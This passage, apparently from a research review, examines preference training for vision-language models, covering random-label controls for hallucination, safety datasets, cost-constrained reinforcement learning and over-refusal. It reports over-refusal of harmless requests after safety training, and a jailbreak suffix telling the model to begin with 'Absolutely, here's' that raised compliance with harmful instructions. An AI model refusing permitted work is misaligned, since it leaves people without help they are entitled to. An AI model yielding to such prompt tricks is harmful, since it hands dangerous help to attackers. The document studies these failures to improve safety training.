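Training on pairs picked by the reward model lowered CHAIR-s by 5.6 points, and training on random pairs lowered it by 3.4. About 60% of the improvement therefore required no information about which answer was better, and would have been wrongly credited to the reward model if random pairs had not been tested.

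The remaining 2.2 points amount to 11 captions out of 500. They may be due to length rather than accuracy, because the scorer-picked pairs also made captions 7% shorter. If false objects occur independently and at a constant rate per word, a CHAIR-s of 44.6% corresponds to an average of $-\log(1 - 0.446) \approx 0.59$ false objects per caption. Shortening the captions by 7% would reduce the average to 0.55 and CHAIR-s to $1 - e^{-0.55} \approx 42.3\%$. This 2.3-point fall would account for the whole difference between the scorer-picked and random sets. CHAIR-i, which shorter captions don't automatically lower, fell by only 0.4 points.

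Li, Fan and colleagues conclude that a round of DPO on a policy's own answers mildly reduces hallucination whatever the labels, and that the benefit of their reward model "is still to be shown". It isn't obvious why random labels should help. They are wrong half the time, so the ideal DPO margin is $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$, and on average the loss doesn't push the policy away from its starting point. Any change must come from the particular pairs in the set or from side effects of training.

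Random pairs reduced the number of captions with a false object from 223 to 206 out of 500, but this could also be chance. The fall is 3.4 points, and the standard error of the difference is about three points if the two sets of captions are treated as separate samples. Comparing the same photographs before and after would be more precise, but the study gives no interval for these differences. CHAIR-i hardly changed with random pairs, which suggests that individual mentions became no more accurate.

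Both explanations weaken the case for the scorer. If training on any pairs reduces hallucination, most of the improvement didn't come from the scorer. If the 3.4-point improvement was due to chance, chance can produce an improvement more than half as large as the scorer's.

#### Limits of the experiment

In the same study, the captions the scorer chose were no better than randomly selected ones, so it is unsurprising that its labels added little. The experiment can't show that a good scorer's labels would also fail. The verified set offers some evidence that accurate labels help, because it lowered CHAIR-i from 8.3% to 7.3%, whereas random pairs lowered it by 0.1 points. But the verified set was also about 70% larger, and CHAIR was used both to label its captions and to measure the result.

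Li, Fan and colleagues trained lightly, with a low learning rate, and the loss ended between 0.64 and 0.68, barely below the 0.69 at which DPO starts. Between 19% and 27% of the pairs were dropped because they were too long, most of them from the exam and maths questions. By contrast, RLAIF-V trained for four rounds, with four passes through the data in each. Heavier training might increase the effect of informative labels, the side effects of training, or both.

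The experiment also covers only one small model, trained on answers it generated itself. Random labels might have a different effect on answers from another source, such as those in Synth-Align, so the 3.4 points can't be subtracted from other results as a correction.

The untrained model's score depends heavily on the set-up. Its CHAIR-s was 44.6% in this experiment, after Li, Fan and colleagues regenerated its captions with a limit of 512 tokens. It was 34.6% on COCO captions in their earlier test of caption selection. That ten-point difference is nearly twice the largest effect of training.

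#### Results reported without a control

A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of the labels, the rest of the training process and chance. Only a comparison with uninformative labels on the same answers isolates the labels' effect. Wijaya and colleagues report no such comparison, so none of Synth-Align's gains can yet be attributed to ArmoRM's choices. Chance or side effects of training could explain the small changes on AMBER and LLaVA-1.6. The 26-point fall on MMHal-Bench is much larger than any change random pairs produced in the Qwen3-VL experiment, but it could still come from the style of the answers or from the grader.

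A control experiment would take little compute. Wijaya and colleagues could keep the 9,000 images, questions and pairs of answers, assign the labels at random, and train again on the same two graphics cards. If the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench stayed near 51%, the improvement could be attributed to the original labels. Another run with labels that always prefer the shorter answer would show how much of the effect comes from length.

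RLAIF-V provides stronger evidence because Yu and colleagues changed only the labelling method in one experiment. With the poorer labels, which came from one overall score per answer, the policy hallucinated almost as often as the untrained model. Claim-by-claim labels more than halved the rate. If training on the policy's own answers were enough to reduce hallucination, the poorer labels should have produced a large improvement too. Unlike random labels, they could have favoured hallucinations and cancelled out a general benefit, but a gap of 32.5 points between the two sets of labels is good evidence that the labels mattered.

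Ouali and colleagues also varied the labeller in their CLIP-DPO experiments. A small policy's AMBER score rose with labels from one CLIP model but fell with labels from a weaker one, and training alone can't explain that difference. In both RLAIF-V and CLIP-DPO, the scorer had access to the image.

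## Does the data make models safer?

Safety here means declining harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and the image often determines whether a request is harmful. *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how best to configure "these attachments" to shoot a group of people from a long distance. The model should help if the picture shows camera lenses but decline if it shows rifle scopes. A model may also refuse a harmless request, such as one for an article condemning domestic violence, because the accompanying image is disturbing.

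Wijaya and colleagues present Synth-Align as an efficient way to make deployment safer, but they report only tests of hallucination and general ability, with no safety benchmark. The dataset covers everyday topics, so it contains little that a model should refuse. ArmoRM does rate safety, but it doesn't see the image, so it would give the same advice about "attachments" the same score whether the picture showed camera lenses or gun scopes.

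### Why fewer hallucinations don't mean safer refusals

Hallucination, where an answer doesn't match the picture, is a separate problem from whether the model should refuse to answer. For example, a model that correctly reads the label on a bottle of chemicals can give more dangerous instructions than one that misreads it.

Safety and hallucination can change separately. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on MM-RLHF, the average success rate of six kinds of attack fell from 40.2% to 13.9%, while the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench stayed at 38.5%. Other hallucination measures improved, but by much less than the safety results. CHAIR-s, for example, fell from 44.0% to 41.7%.

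Wu and colleagues trained three models on RLHF-V's hallucination corrections, and the average safety scores changed by only +0.04, +0.38 and −0.29 points. This doesn't settle whether hallucination data affects safety, because RLHF-V may have been too small to have much effect whatever its subject. Wijaya and colleagues list it at just 1,400 pairs, and the first of the three models gained only 0.8 points when trained on 1,000 of Wu and colleagues' own safety pairs.

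### Four datasets and who labelled them

The labels in the main safety datasets come from three different sources: general judge models, people and reward models.

For *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched a web collection for images related to 53 kinds of harm, had Google's Gemini models write three prompts for each image, and collected answers from 12 models. GPT-4V, the judge model, then compared each pair of answers in both orders and picked the better one, considering harmlessness and helpfulness together. People agreed with 94% to 98% of its choices, depending on the type of prompt.

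Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on these pairs, with either DPO or PPO, cut its unsafe rate from 44.2% to zero on HarmEval, SPA-VL's own test of 265 questions. A model with a true unsafe rate of about 1% could still score zero on a test of this size. The DPO result comes from a run on 30,000 pairs, and the run on 90,000 pairs produced two unsafe answers.

Helpfulness scores rose too, from about 51% after training on 100 pairs to 70% after training on 90,000, on a set of general requests called Anthropic-Helpful. But GPT-4 graded these answers on safety as well as helpfulness, so the scores don't measure helpfulness alone. The test also doesn't count refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

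Human annotators labelled MM-RLHF, in which 1,999 of the 29,997 questions concern safety. They scored helpfulness, faithfulness and ethics separately, then gave the answers one overall ranking. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained on the resulting pairs with a version of DPO that raises $\beta$ when their reward model gives the two answers widely different scores. The reward model therefore affected how much each pair counted in training, but the annotators chose the preferred answer.

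About two-thirds of the fall in attack success came from two tests involving sexual or otherwise explicit material. But attacks that alter an image to force a particular output succeeded 40% of the time, up from 37%, and accuracy at identifying risks fell from 82% to 76%. The model's win rate on WildVision, a benchmark of ordinary conversation, rose from 15.2% to 37.2%.

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair of answers in its BeaverTails-V dataset two labels, one for the more helpful answer and one for the safer one. The paper justifies this labelling by citing evidence that GPT-4o matches human annotators, which implies that GPT-4o made the labels. Two models trained on those labels then scored the policy's answers during reinforcement learning.

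ContraSafe-VL comes closest to Synth-Align's method because reward models chose its preferred answers. Wu and colleagues first had a judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, compare answers for harmlessness and for helpfulness, then trained a reward model on each set of verdicts. The two reward models scored nine answers to each question. The answer with the highest combined score became the chosen one, and a random answer from the other eight became the rejected one. Unlike ArmoRM, these reward models score each answer using both the image and the question.

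| Dataset | Size | Source of labels | Training | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 93,258 training pairs | Judge model (GPT-4V) | DPO or PPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unsafe answers 44.2% to 0% | Help score about 51% to 70% as data grew |
| BeaverTails-V | About 32,000 questions | Judge model (apparently GPT-4o) | Constrained reinforcement learning, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Beats untrained model in 68% of comparisons | Beats untrained model in 75% of comparisons |
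| MM-RLHF | 120,000 pairs, 7% of questions on safety | People | Weighted DPO, LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Attack success 40.2% to 13.9% | WildVision win rate 15.2% to 37.2% |
| ContraSafe-VL | 53,101 pairs | Reward models | Worked examples, then DPO with an added loss, Qwen2-VL-7B | Unsafe answers 28.5% to 3.1% | General ability 46.9 to 46.0 |

The rows can't be used to rank the three kinds of label, because the base models, tests and graders all differ. Wu and colleagues offer a closer comparison. They tuned three models on 20,000 of ContraSafe-VL's chosen answers, then gave each a further round of preference training on one of five datasets. The average share of safe responses over eight tests was:

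| Preference data | Labels | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.1% | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| RLHF-V | People | 87.2% | 89.4% | 90.2% |
| MM-RLHF | People | 95.5% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| SPA-VL | Judge model | 93.8% | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| BeaverTails-V | Judge model | 93.7% | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| ContraSafe-VL | Reward models | 96.9% | 96.9% | 96.4% |

MM-RLHF's human labels did better than both sets of judge-model labels on Qwen2-VL and worse than both on the other two models. ContraSafe-VL did best on all three, but it is impossible to tell how much of its lead came from its labels, because the comparison favoured it in three ways. The starting models had already been trained on its answers, and only its runs used an extra loss that compares images. SingGuard-8B, the model that graded the responses, had also been used in deciding which of ContraSafe-VL's questions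 counted as unsafe.

Newer models also start out safer, so they have less room to improve. Before this training, Qwen3-VL-8B gave safe responses 92.0% of the time, compared with 71.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Tuning on worked examples made Qwen3-VL-8B slightly less safe, and preference training on ContraSafe-VL then raised its rate of safe responses to 96.4%.

### Separate scores for help and harm

When a request is harmful, the more helpful answer is often the more dangerous one. Ji and colleagues used DPO to train one copy of LLaVA-1.5 on the helpfulness labels of BeaverTails-V and another on its safety labels. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original LLaVA-1.5. The model trained for helpfulness won 23.5% of the safety comparisons, and the model trained for safety won 79.3%.

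A single Bradley-Terry score can't mark both answers in a pair as unacceptable. If both give dangerous instructions, one still becomes the chosen answer. MD-Judge, a safety classifier, flagged 11.7% of SPA-VL's chosen answers and 42.2% of its rejected answers as unsafe.

One solution is to score the two qualities separately. Meta did this for Llama 2, a text model, by training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, according to *A Survey of Multimodal Large Language Model from A Data-centric Perspective* (2024). Ji and colleagues go further and treat safety as a limit that the policy has to respect. They fit a reward model $R$ to the helpfulness labels in the usual way and a cost model $C$ to the safety labels. The cost model's loss includes an extra term for each answer,

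$$-\log \sigma\big(s \cdot C(x,y)\big)$$

where $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. This pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe answers below it, so the cost model can reject both answers in a pair. The goal of training is then

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0$$

To pursue this goal with ordinary training steps, Ji and colleagues combine the scores into $R - \lambda C$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ sets the price of harm. Suppose a user sends a photograph of two cleaning products that give off poisonous gas when mixed, and asks for the strongest way to combine them. These are invented scores for two answers:

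| Answer | Reward | Cost | $R - \lambda C$ at $\lambda = 0.30$ | $R - \lambda C$ at $\lambda = 0.35$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives mixing instructions | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Warns of the gas and suggests using one product | 1.2 | −1.0 | 1.50 | 1.55 |

A helpfulness score alone would favour the instructions. The warning overtakes them once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.32. The developers don't have to find that value themselves, because training adjusts the multiplier:

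$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - b)$$

Here $J_C$ is the policy's average cost, $b$ is the permitted level and $\alpha$ is the step size. With $J_C = 0.5$, $b = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, one update moves $\lambda$ from 0.30 to 0.35 and reverses the ranking. When the average cost drops below $b$, $\lambda$ falls again and helpfulness counts for more.

Ji and colleagues found that unlimited updates could make training collapse, so they capped the multiplier $\lambda$. When they kept $\lambda$ fixed on Qwen2-VL-7B, the results depended heavily on the value chosen, and in extreme cases the model wrote gibberish. With an adjustable $\lambda$, the model won about 70% of comparisons on both helpfulness and safety, whatever the starting value.

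The method is a compromise between safety and helpfulness, and it doesn't produce the safest model. On BeaverTails-V's own test, LLaVA-1.5 trained this way won 57.9% of the safety comparisons and 77.0% of the helpfulness comparisons against the original model. A version trained by reinforcement learning on the safety labels alone won 95.7% of the safety comparisons. These win rates don't show how many answers remained harmful, because an answer can win by being less harmful than the original model's.

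A limit on the average cost can also let very harmful answers through. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one very harmful answer with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. The cost model also makes mistakes, and it needs more data than the reward model. With 5,000 pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of helpfulness pairs correctly, while the cost model ranked only 54.5% of safety pairs correctly. With 30,000 pairs, the cost model reached 80.4% and put 89.7% of answers on the correct side of zero.

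ContraSafe-VL scores each answer for harmlessness and helpfulness but sets no limit on harm. Wu and colleagues put both scores on a common scale and add them, with a weight of 0.8 or 0.9 on harmlessness, depending on the model they are training. Suppose a harmful answer scores −0.5 for harmlessness and 2.5 for helpfulness, and a refusal scores 0.5 and −2.0. At a weight of 0.8, the harmful answer gets 0.1 and the refusal gets 0. A high enough helpfulness score can therefore outweigh harm. This matters less when one of the nine answers is both safe and useful, because it will usually score higher than both the harmful answer and the refusal.

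### Refusing too much

A safety test needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model could pass a test with only harmful requests by refusing everything. In a July 2026 experiment, Yao and colleagues showed that a badly designed reward can favour refusal whenever the policy is uncertain.

In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 released models to describe images containing a written instruction. Some instructions were harmful, such as a question about making a bomb, and others were matched harmless versions. The ideal response to a harmful instruction, which they call safe completion, describes the picture and warns about the text without spreading its details.

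GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the images with harmful text, compared with 0.6% of those with harmless text. GPT-5 refused only 2.8%, but almost all its other responses answered directly without the warning. GPT-5-Nano had the best rate of safe completion, at 12.9%.

Some responses counted as refusals were also safe completions. The human baseline scored 100% for both, so the two categories overlap, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5-Nano's refusal rate was 14.5%, and most of those responses were apparently safe completions. GPT-4.1 achieved safe completion in only 0.2% of cases, so almost none of its refusals were of this kind.

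The test covers one instruction and images of text, not ordinary scenes, and developers have since released newer models. Ren and colleagues compared finished models, not the same model before and after safety training, so they couldn't measure how much over-refusal the training caused. They attribute the differences between models to developers' safety policies, since model size didn't explain them.

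Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that safety preference training can make a model refuse more harmless requests than it did originally. For Qwen2-VL-7B, they varied the number of ContraSafe-VL pairs:

| Pairs | Safe responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 4.1% |
| 5,000 | 91.4% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 93.2% | 7.0% |
| 20,000 | 95.9% | 8.9% |
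| 30,000 | 96.7% | 8.5% |
| 53,101 | 96.9% | 6.3% |

Most of the safety gain came with the first 20,000 pairs, but over-refusal of harmless requests was also highest at that point. More data then reduced over-refusal without making the model less safe, so a developer who tracked only safety might have stopped adding data too early.

### Refusals triggered by wording

A model can pass many supposedly visual safety tests without using the image. In *SPA-VL*, one prompt asks for "the most degrading and ageist way" to mark a birthday. The harm is all in the words, so a model can learn to refuse such prompts from the text alone. *VLSBench* (2024) compared safety training on text with safety training on images and text, and found that simple training on text was enough to do well on common multimodal safety tests.

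Ji and colleagues measured how much the images matter by running the prompts with and without them. Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of SPA-VL's prompts without the images and 10.8% with them. On BeaverTails-V, the rate rose from 3.6% to 27.6%. The images therefore matter much more in BeaverTails-V, and a model that has learned only from wording is more likely to fail there.

Refusals based on wording are also easier to get around. After DPO on 5,000 SPA-VL pairs, LLaVA-1.5 complied with 10% of plain harmful instructions in AdvBench, a text-only test. It complied with 40% when the instruction ended by telling it to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's". Training on 30,000 pairs reduced both rates to zero.

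The mix of models that supplied the answers also mattered. With about 10,000 pairs each, the same trick succeeded 65.4% of the time with answers from only the three safest models, 60.8% with answers from the five least safe, and 6.5% with answers from all 12. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that a policy needs training on both good and bad answers. A mixed pool probably makes the gap between safe and unsafe answers clearer, but it also ties safety to the style of particular models.

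Changing the appearance or language of harmful text can alter a model's response even when the meaning stays the same. In DUAL-Bench, a noisy background raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70% to 82%. With the text translated into Chinese, Qwen2.5-VL-32B directly described 61% of images, down from 80%.

Models still have difficulty with harm that comes from the combination of words and image. *MSTS* (2025) contains 400 unsafe prompts, each with text and an image, in 40 hazard categories. It tested two vision-language models on these prompts and on text-only versions. The models more often misunderstood the versions with images and responded unsafely to them. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B, before safety training, gave unsafe responses to 22.2% of harmful requests on VLSU, a 2025 benchmark for joint understanding of images and text.

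### Same words, different images

ContraSafe-VL's main remedy is a set of 10,115 image pairs. Each pair has two versions of an image and one question, which is harmful with only one version. Wu and colleagues made the second version with an image-editing model, making some harmful images safe and some safe images harmful so that traces of editing wouldn't reveal the label. Three models then labelled each version as safe or harmful by majority vote.

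The training loss keeps the answer fixed and compares the two images, $m$ and $m'$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m',q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m',q)}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $y$ is the answer that suits image $m$. In the example about attachments, $y$ might be advice on camera lenses, where $m$ shows the lenses and $m'$ shows rifle scopes. If the log-ratio is 3 with the lenses and −2 with the scopes, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. Unlike the ordinary DPO loss, this loss stays at 0.69 if the policy relies on a text-only shortcut, because the log-ratio is then the same for both images.

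Training with both losses reduced Qwen2-VL-7B's rate of unsafe responses to harmful requests from 22.2% to 1.4% on VLSU and from 20.0% to 3.5% on VLSBench. Tuning on worked examples accounts for most of the improvement on VLSU but little of it on VLSBench, where the unsafe rate was still 17.2% after that tuning alone.

Wu and colleagues also trained one version of the model without the image pairs and another with random crops of the original image in place of the edited images. Both changes worsened the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. This is good evidence that the edited images help, although removing the pairs also reduced the amount of training data.

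Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a smaller change, training the connector between the vision encoder and the language model as well as the language model. With DPO on 30,000 pairs, this made little difference to the success of text-only attacks but lowered the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 1.6% to 0.6%. They suggest that training the connector helps a model detect harmful content in images, but the rates are too low for a firm conclusion.

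A developer can also use a separate guard model to check the policy's output. Ji and colleagues trained one to check both questions and answers, and had the policy write a new answer whenever the guard rejected the old one. Five rounds of this improved safety by an average of 40.9%. The guard wrongly flagged 20% of safe examples, compared with 71% for Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's existing guard model. A false alarm only adds another attempt if the next answer passes, but a guard that wrongly flags a harmless question may reject every answer to it.
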